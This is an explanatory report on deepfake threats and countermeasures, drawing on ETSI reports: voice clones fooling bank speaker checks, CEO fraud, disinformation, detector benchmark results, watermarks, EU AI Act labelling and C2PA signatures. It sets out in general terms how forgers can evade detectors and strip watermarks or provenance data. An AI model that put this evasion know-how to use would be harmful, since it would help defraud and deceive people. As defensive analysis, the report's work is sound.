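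Not every passport supports a procedure for detecting copied chip data. ETSI still requires providers to protect against such copies, but concedes that this can be hard to do reliably without such a procedure.

A genuine chip also doesn't show who is holding the passport. The provider still has to compare the applicant's face with the stored photo, and a thief could pass that check with a convincing fake of the owner's face. The photo may also be a morph that matches two people, since some countries let people supply their own passport picture. ETSI recommends checking for morphs but doesn't require it. Providers should also check whether the document has been reported stolen, but not every country offers a service for this, and the records can be days out of date.

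The law also prevents some banks from using the safest method. In Germany, according to ANSSI and BSI, only government services may read the personal and biometric data on the chip, and only after an official has compared the holder with the printed picture.

### Voice checks by telephone

Telephone checks have no document or picture to verify. ETSI, citing a 2023 Vice article by Joseph Cox, reports that a journalist got past a British bank's automatic speaker recognition with a voice made by ElevenLabs. ETSI doesn't mention how many attempts it took or whether the bank asked for anything besides the voice. The case shows that such an attack was possible with a publicly available service, but not how often it would succeed.

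For systems that verify callers by voice, ETSI recommends asking callers to say hard-to-pronounce words that voice generators reproduce poorly. This will probably help less as the generators improve. ETSI's TS 119 461 doesn't address voice cloning, because its biometric requirements cover only faces. The CEN specification can also apply to voice recognition, according to Carta, although it mainly targets faces for now. It is safer for a bank to treat the voice as one piece of evidence among several.

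### Payment approvals

In CEO fraud, the attacker poses as a senior person in an organisation and asks an employee to transfer a large sum. ETSI cites a 2020 case reported by Forbes, in which attackers faked a company director's voice to deceive a bank manager in Hong Kong and obtained $35 million. The report doesn't say what else they used to make the request believable, so it is unclear how much the fake voice contributed to the fraud.

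Attackers can also use AI-written text for fraud. ETSI cites a 2021 study in which people were more likely to click on links in phishing e-mails written by AI than in those written by humans. Click rates are more relevant to fraud than whether readers can tell who wrote a news article, because they measure what the recipients did.

ETSI gives no real case of a duplication attack, in which an attacker uses many fake copies at once, but arithmetic shows why one could work. Suppose each person called has a 50% chance of noticing the fake, and anyone who notices immediately warns everyone else. An attacker who calls people one at a time will deceive about one person on average before the warning goes out, while an attacker who makes 20 calls at once will deceive about ten.

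Training employees to expect fakes may improve these odds, but ETSI considers changing the procedure more robust. Companies should always confirm important decisions and large payments with multi-factor authentication, which combines different kinds of proof, such as a password and a registered device. This is the best advice in the chapter because it works even if the fake is perfect. It also works against duplication, since every copy would need the real person's password and device.

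ETSI doesn't specify whose identity the company confirms, though much depends on this. If the accountant logs in to the bank with a password and a code, this proves only that the accountant is making the payment. To stop the fraud, the director who supposedly gave the order has to confirm it with their own credentials, through a channel that the caller didn't choose. The rule also has to apply to requests described as urgent or secret, as fraudulent ones usually are. If the director can replace a lost device just by phoning the help desk, the company's security again depends on someone recognising a voice.

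## Disinformation and defamation, and how detection, labels and signatures address them

Fakes aimed at the public are harder to stop than those aimed at a bank or company. A bank can redesign its identity check and a company can change how it approves payments, but nobody has that kind of control over what people see on social media. ETSI distinguishes attacks on public opinion from attacks on one person's reputation.

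### Attacks on public opinion

Attackers influence opinion by publishing media in which powerful people appear to say, write or do things they never did. A fake can work even if it is soon exposed. For example, if a forged video of a chief executive announcing heavy losses pushes down the share price, an attacker who has bet on the fall can take the profit before anyone exposes the video. But according to ETSI, disparaging a competitor has a lasting effect only if the attacker keeps doing it.

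ETSI points out that single events have often swung opinion before an election, and a fake released the evening before the vote would leave little time for a correction. Attackers can also discredit a party gradually by publishing one fake after another. Language models can write large numbers of false articles in the style of real news media, as well as posts by invented supporters. Such posts, known as astroturfing, extend a campaign's reach or hide its origin.

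ETSI also describes deepfakes as a propaganda tool in war. In March 2022, a video circulated in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, seemed to announce his country's surrender to Russia. People quickly recognised the low-quality video as a deepfake, so it is poor evidence that deepfakes work as propaganda, but some saw it as a sign that more sophisticated ones would follow.

ETSI doubts that propagandists always need deepfakes. It cites a 2020 threat assessment from Georgetown University, which argues that manual editing and real footage taken out of context often achieve more for the effort. ETSI's example is the disinformation campaign before the 2016 US election, in which the attackers preferred scale to quality. The Pelosi video, mentioned elsewhere in the report, is an even better example, since somebody only had to slow it down.

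This argument depends on costs, and deepfakes have become much cheaper to make since 2020. But putting a false caption on old footage still costs nothing, and a deepfake detector has nothing to find because the footage is genuine.

### Attacks on a person

In personal defamation, the attacker and the victim often know each other. The attacker usually wants to humiliate the victim and spreads the fake among people the victim knows. ETSI says that sexually explicit videos with the victim's face inserted are particularly widespread and that most victims are women, citing a 2019 Forbes article.

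EU lawmakers have since reached a similar view. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, refers to the "widespread use" of AI systems that make intimate material without consent, and to the proliferation of "nudification" apps. Since 2 December 2026, companies have not been allowed to offer AI systems in the EU that are intended to make such material or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce either kind of material. For intimate material, it applies only to realistic depictions of identifiable people who haven't explicitly consented.

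The law also bans deployers from using AI for this purpose. The AI Act defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system professionally, so this part probably doesn't apply to the former partner or classmate whom ETSI describes as the typical attacker. The ban hinders such attackers mainly by making the apps harder to get, and their victims have to rely on other laws.

### Which harms have become common

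Fraud using the faces of well-known people is now routine, according to *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026). Its examples from 2026 include fake videos of the governor of the Bank of Italy promoting investment scams and fake celebrity endorsements of crypto schemes. It also mentions AI-generated political ads before the US midterm elections, but the existence of these ads is not evidence that they changed votes.

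These examples can't show which harm is most frequent, but they do show a gap in ETSI's scheme. An investment scam uses a public figure's face, as political disinformation does, but takes money from individuals, as phishing does. ETSI's best advice against payment fraud, confirmation with multi-factor authentication, is of little use against these scams because the victims intend to make the payment.

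### Awareness training

ETSI's first general countermeasure is to teach people what deepfakes can do. Companies and social networks can tailor this information to the attacks their employees or users are likely to face. ETSI expects people who know about the threat to examine media and their origin much more carefully, but cites no study that measured this.

Training can also teach people to look for particular flaws, such as badly rendered teeth. ETSI warns that such advice may quickly become outdated, and the test by Shykula and colleagues supports the warning. The participants, mostly students at technical universities who presumably knew that AI can generate video, recognised only 25% of the clips that the generator LTX 2.3 had made from the first frame of a real video. They also called 24% of the real videos fake, so they evidently saw no difference. But they recognised about 76% of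 the clips from Grok Imagine and 75% of those from Wan 2.6. Visible flaws are disappearing from some generators sooner than from others, and a viewer doesn't know which generator a forger used.

Advice about checking a video's source and context stays useful longer than advice about spotting flaws, because it doesn't depend on the fake having any. But it only helps people who check. ETSI's *Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI* (TR 104 159, 2026) notes that users often share content without verifying it, especially if it confirms their beliefs or makes them angry or afraid.

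### Detection software

Forensic software looks for traces of forgery, such as blurred areas, sudden changes of colour or faulty pixels where an inserted face meets the original picture. In texts, it can look for repeated use of a small set of words. Developers can also train an AI system on real and fake examples and let it find the differences itself. ETSI expects an arms race, since attackers can adapt to any known detector. It also reports that many detectors work only in the laboratory and fail with a different recording device or generator.

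Shykula and colleagues tested this with nine recent video detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The researchers ran the detectors, without further training, on a newer collection of face swaps and talking heads, and then on their own fully generated clips. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real video. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

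The nine detectors scored between 76% and 94% on the face swaps and talking heads, but only between 44% and 70% on the new clips. The detector that did best on the older type of fake fell from 94% to 50%. These scores are averages, and results varied widely between generators. One detector, PwTF-DVD, scored 93% on clips that Wan 2.2 had made from text, but only 27% on those from Google's Veo 3.1. A score so far below 50% means it usually rated the Veo clips as more genuine than the real videos.

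The test was hard for the detectors because they had been trained to find altered faces, not fully generated scenes. When the researchers retrained one detector on clips from a single open generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, its score rose from 77% to 96% on Veo 3.1 and from 67% to 97% on Grok Imagine, although it had seen neither during training. This suggests that much of the failure came from old training data. But its score on another commercial generator, Kling 3.0, didn't improve, and training on LTX 2.3 instead lowered the average, so developers can't easily know in advance which new examples will help.

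People and software also failed on different clips, which is a good reason to combine software with human review. The LTX clips that fooled the students were among the easier ones for several detectors. The students recognised Grok Imagine clips fairly well, but eight of the nine detectors scored below 50% on them.

Detectors also have trouble with material from social media. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that in an earlier test, open-source detectors lost about half of their score on deepfakes that people had shared online in 2024. A loss that large would bring a detector that started near 100% down to roughly the level of chance. No commercial detector in that test reached 90% accuracy. In another test, simple changes to picture quality defeated most open-source detectors. TR 104 159 gives a likely reason. Platforms compress and shrink what users upload, which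 removes some of the traces and adds new ones.

If the fakes in a collection differ from the real pictures in compression or resolution, a detector can also score well in the laboratory by learning to recognise the file format instead of the forgery. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* reports this flaw in GenImage, a large collection of generated pictures.

### Why most alarms can be false

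Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Take 10,000 clips, of which 100 are fake, and a detector that is right 90% of the time on both kinds. It flags 90 of the fakes, but also 10% of the 9,900 genuine clips, which is 990. The share of correct alarms is

$\frac{90}{90 + 990} \approx 8\%$

For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.9% of the genuine clips. In the test by Shykula and colleagues, the best detector on the new clips wrongly flagged about 36% of genuine clips and missed about 36% of fakes at the setting where the two error rates were equal. In the example, it would flag 64 fakes and about 3,550 genuine clips, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

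A platform that automatically deleted everything such a detector flagged would do more harm than good. Such detectors are more useful to fact-checkers, who look at clips that somebody already suspects. If half of those clips are fake, 90% of the ones the first detector flags are fake.

Even after a detector correctly flags a clip as a deepfake, somebody has to decide what to do with it. ETSI points out in TR 104 159 that this requires judging whether the clip misrepresents a person or causes harm, and a satirical video may do neither.

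### Watermarks and marked training data

ETSI describes two ways to make deepfakes easier to detect by deliberately adding a pattern. The owner of a data set can hide patterns in the training data, so that a generator trained on it leaves recognisable traces in its output. ETSI compares this to a poisoning attack, in which somebody tampers with training data to influence a system, but here the purpose is defensive. A company can also make its tool watermark everything it produces.

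Both methods work only if the forger uses the marked data or tool. ETSI adds that the forger must also be unaware of the mark. A forger is likely to know about a watermark that the law requires or a company advertises, so such a mark has to be difficult to remove. Editing and compression can also weaken it unintentionally.

Google has a watermark called SynthID. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names Apple, ElevenLabs, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the AI companies that Google works with to promote trust across platforms. If many popular services mark their output, a careless forger is more likely to leave a trace. Forgers who take more care can still avoid the mark by downloading an open model and removing the code that adds it, or by using an app whose makers choose not to mark its output.

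### Labels under the AI Act

When ETSI published its report in 2023, the AI Act was still a proposal. It was to require clear labels on deepfakes, but ETSI questioned whether this would reduce their spread without good detection and enforcement. The EU has since adopted the Act, and its Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm.

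Article 50 requires providers of AI systems to mark the systems' output in a machine-readable form. Deployers, who use the systems, must tell people clearly that a deepfake is artificial. Providers whose systems were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December that year to add the marks, so both duties now apply in full. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

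The Act defines deepfakes differently from ETSI, as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio and video that closely resemble existing people, animals, things, places or events, and that someone could wrongly believe to be genuine or true. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist. An AI-generated crowd in an empty hall could therefore count under the Act, although ETSI's definition excludes it. An elephant driving a car would not count under the Act. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

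The Act's definition of a deepfake excludes text, but a separate rule covers AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Deployers must label this text unless it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The slowed-down Pelosi video would need no label because it was made without AI.

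The larger limit is that the labelling duty applies only to professional users. A private person who posts a deepfake doesn't have to label it, and fraudsters and hostile governments won't label theirs. A label also doesn't make illegal content legal. Article 50 doesn't require platforms to keep the providers' marks, though the Commission encourages them to. The marks can help very large platforms meet their duty under the EU's Digital Services Act to assess and reduce risks such as disinformation.

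Six independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply, and the European Commission announced it in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling of AI-generated content* (2026). The code has one section for providers and another for deployers, and asks providers to combine several layers of marking. It had 266 signatories by 18 November 2026, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026).

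Many makers of the relevant tools haven't signed. Six companies made the seven video generators that Shykula and colleagues tested, and only Google has signed. The other five are Alibaba, Tencent, Lightricks, Kling AI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which makes Grok Imagine. ElevenLabs hasn't signed either. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the law if it offers its system in the EU, but it has to show its compliance in some other way. The signatories of the section for deployers include Bulgari, Lufthansa and many advertising agencies, which were unlikely to produce political disinformation anyway.

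ETSI's doubt about labels therefore still holds. Labels help people recognise synthetic media from companies that follow the rules, and the machine-readable marks may help catch some forgers who use ordinary commercial tools.

### How signatures work

Detectors and labels are meant to identify fakes. To counter fakes that target public opinion, ETSI also recommends that genuine sources use digital signatures to prove that a video or statement comes from them. Digital signatures also protect the data on passport chips.

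Suppose a president's office wants to publish a video $m$. Its software first computes the video's hash, which changes completely if anyone alters even one pixel:

$h = H(m)$

The office has a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the other one. The software uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash, and attaches it to the video:

$s = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{private}, h)$

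A viewer's software computes the hash of the video it receives and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches. If somebody has changed the video, the hash is different and the check fails. A forger can't produce a valid signature for another video without the private key.

The viewer must also know that the public key belongs to the president's office. Otherwise a forger could create a pair of keys, publish one under the president's name and sign any fake with the other. Usually an organisation that the viewer's software already trusts issues a signed certificate confirming who owns the key. Security then depends on that organisation checking identities properly and on the office keeping its private key safe.

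ETSI names one project that takes this approach, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Its specification describes how to attach signed information about a file's origin and history, such as who made it and which tools changed it. A simple signature becomes invalid after any change, even a harmless crop, but with C2PA an editing program can record the change and sign the new version.

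A valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the content is true. A government can sign a staged video, and a camera that signs its recordings will also sign footage of a deepfake playing on a screen. A missing signature usually proves nothing, since most genuine recordings don't have one.

### Objections to C2PA

ETSI is more critical of C2PA in TR 104 159 than it was in 2023. The makers of harmful tools won't take part, and attackers will try to strip the provenance information from the file. The report is slightly inconsistent, because it first describes this information as difficult to remove and then says that anyone with a metadata editor can easily remove some of it. A signature reveals changes to the signed information, but it can't stop someone deleting the whole record.

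Provenance also does not help much with sexual deepfakes, because a victim may be able to prove that a video is fake and still suffer the same humiliation. The ban on the apps and the removal of the material are more useful in these cases.

ETSI writes that many organisations have signed up to C2PA, and Google's Massin says that the company is working to speed up its adoption. But membership is a poor measure of use, and TR 104 159 gives no figure for how many of the pictures and videos in circulation carry C2PA information or how often it survives an upload.

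Signing can still help sources who want people to believe them. If the Ukrainian president's office signed every video it published, and platforms showed viewers which videos were signed, the missing signature on the surrender video would have been a strong warning. This works only if the office never forgets to sign and viewers know that it signs all its videos. Signing could be especially useful against market manipulation, where exposing a fake after an hour is too late, because a trading firm's software can check the signature on a company's announcement in a fraction of a second.

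ETSI warns that as signatures become common, users may start to distrust genuine material that lacks one. People can then also more easily dismiss an embarrassing but genuine recording as a deepfake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. Gazis and colleagues distinguish this deliberate denial from a more general loss of trust in recordings as evidence.

C2PA can't fully avoid this problem, because its benefits and risks both grow as more files are signed. While few files have signatures, a missing one means little. Once most files have them, viewers will suspect unsigned ones, including a video from a witness with an old phone or a secret recording of a politician. The politician won't sign the recording, and the person who made it may have to stay anonymous and so be unable to sign it either.
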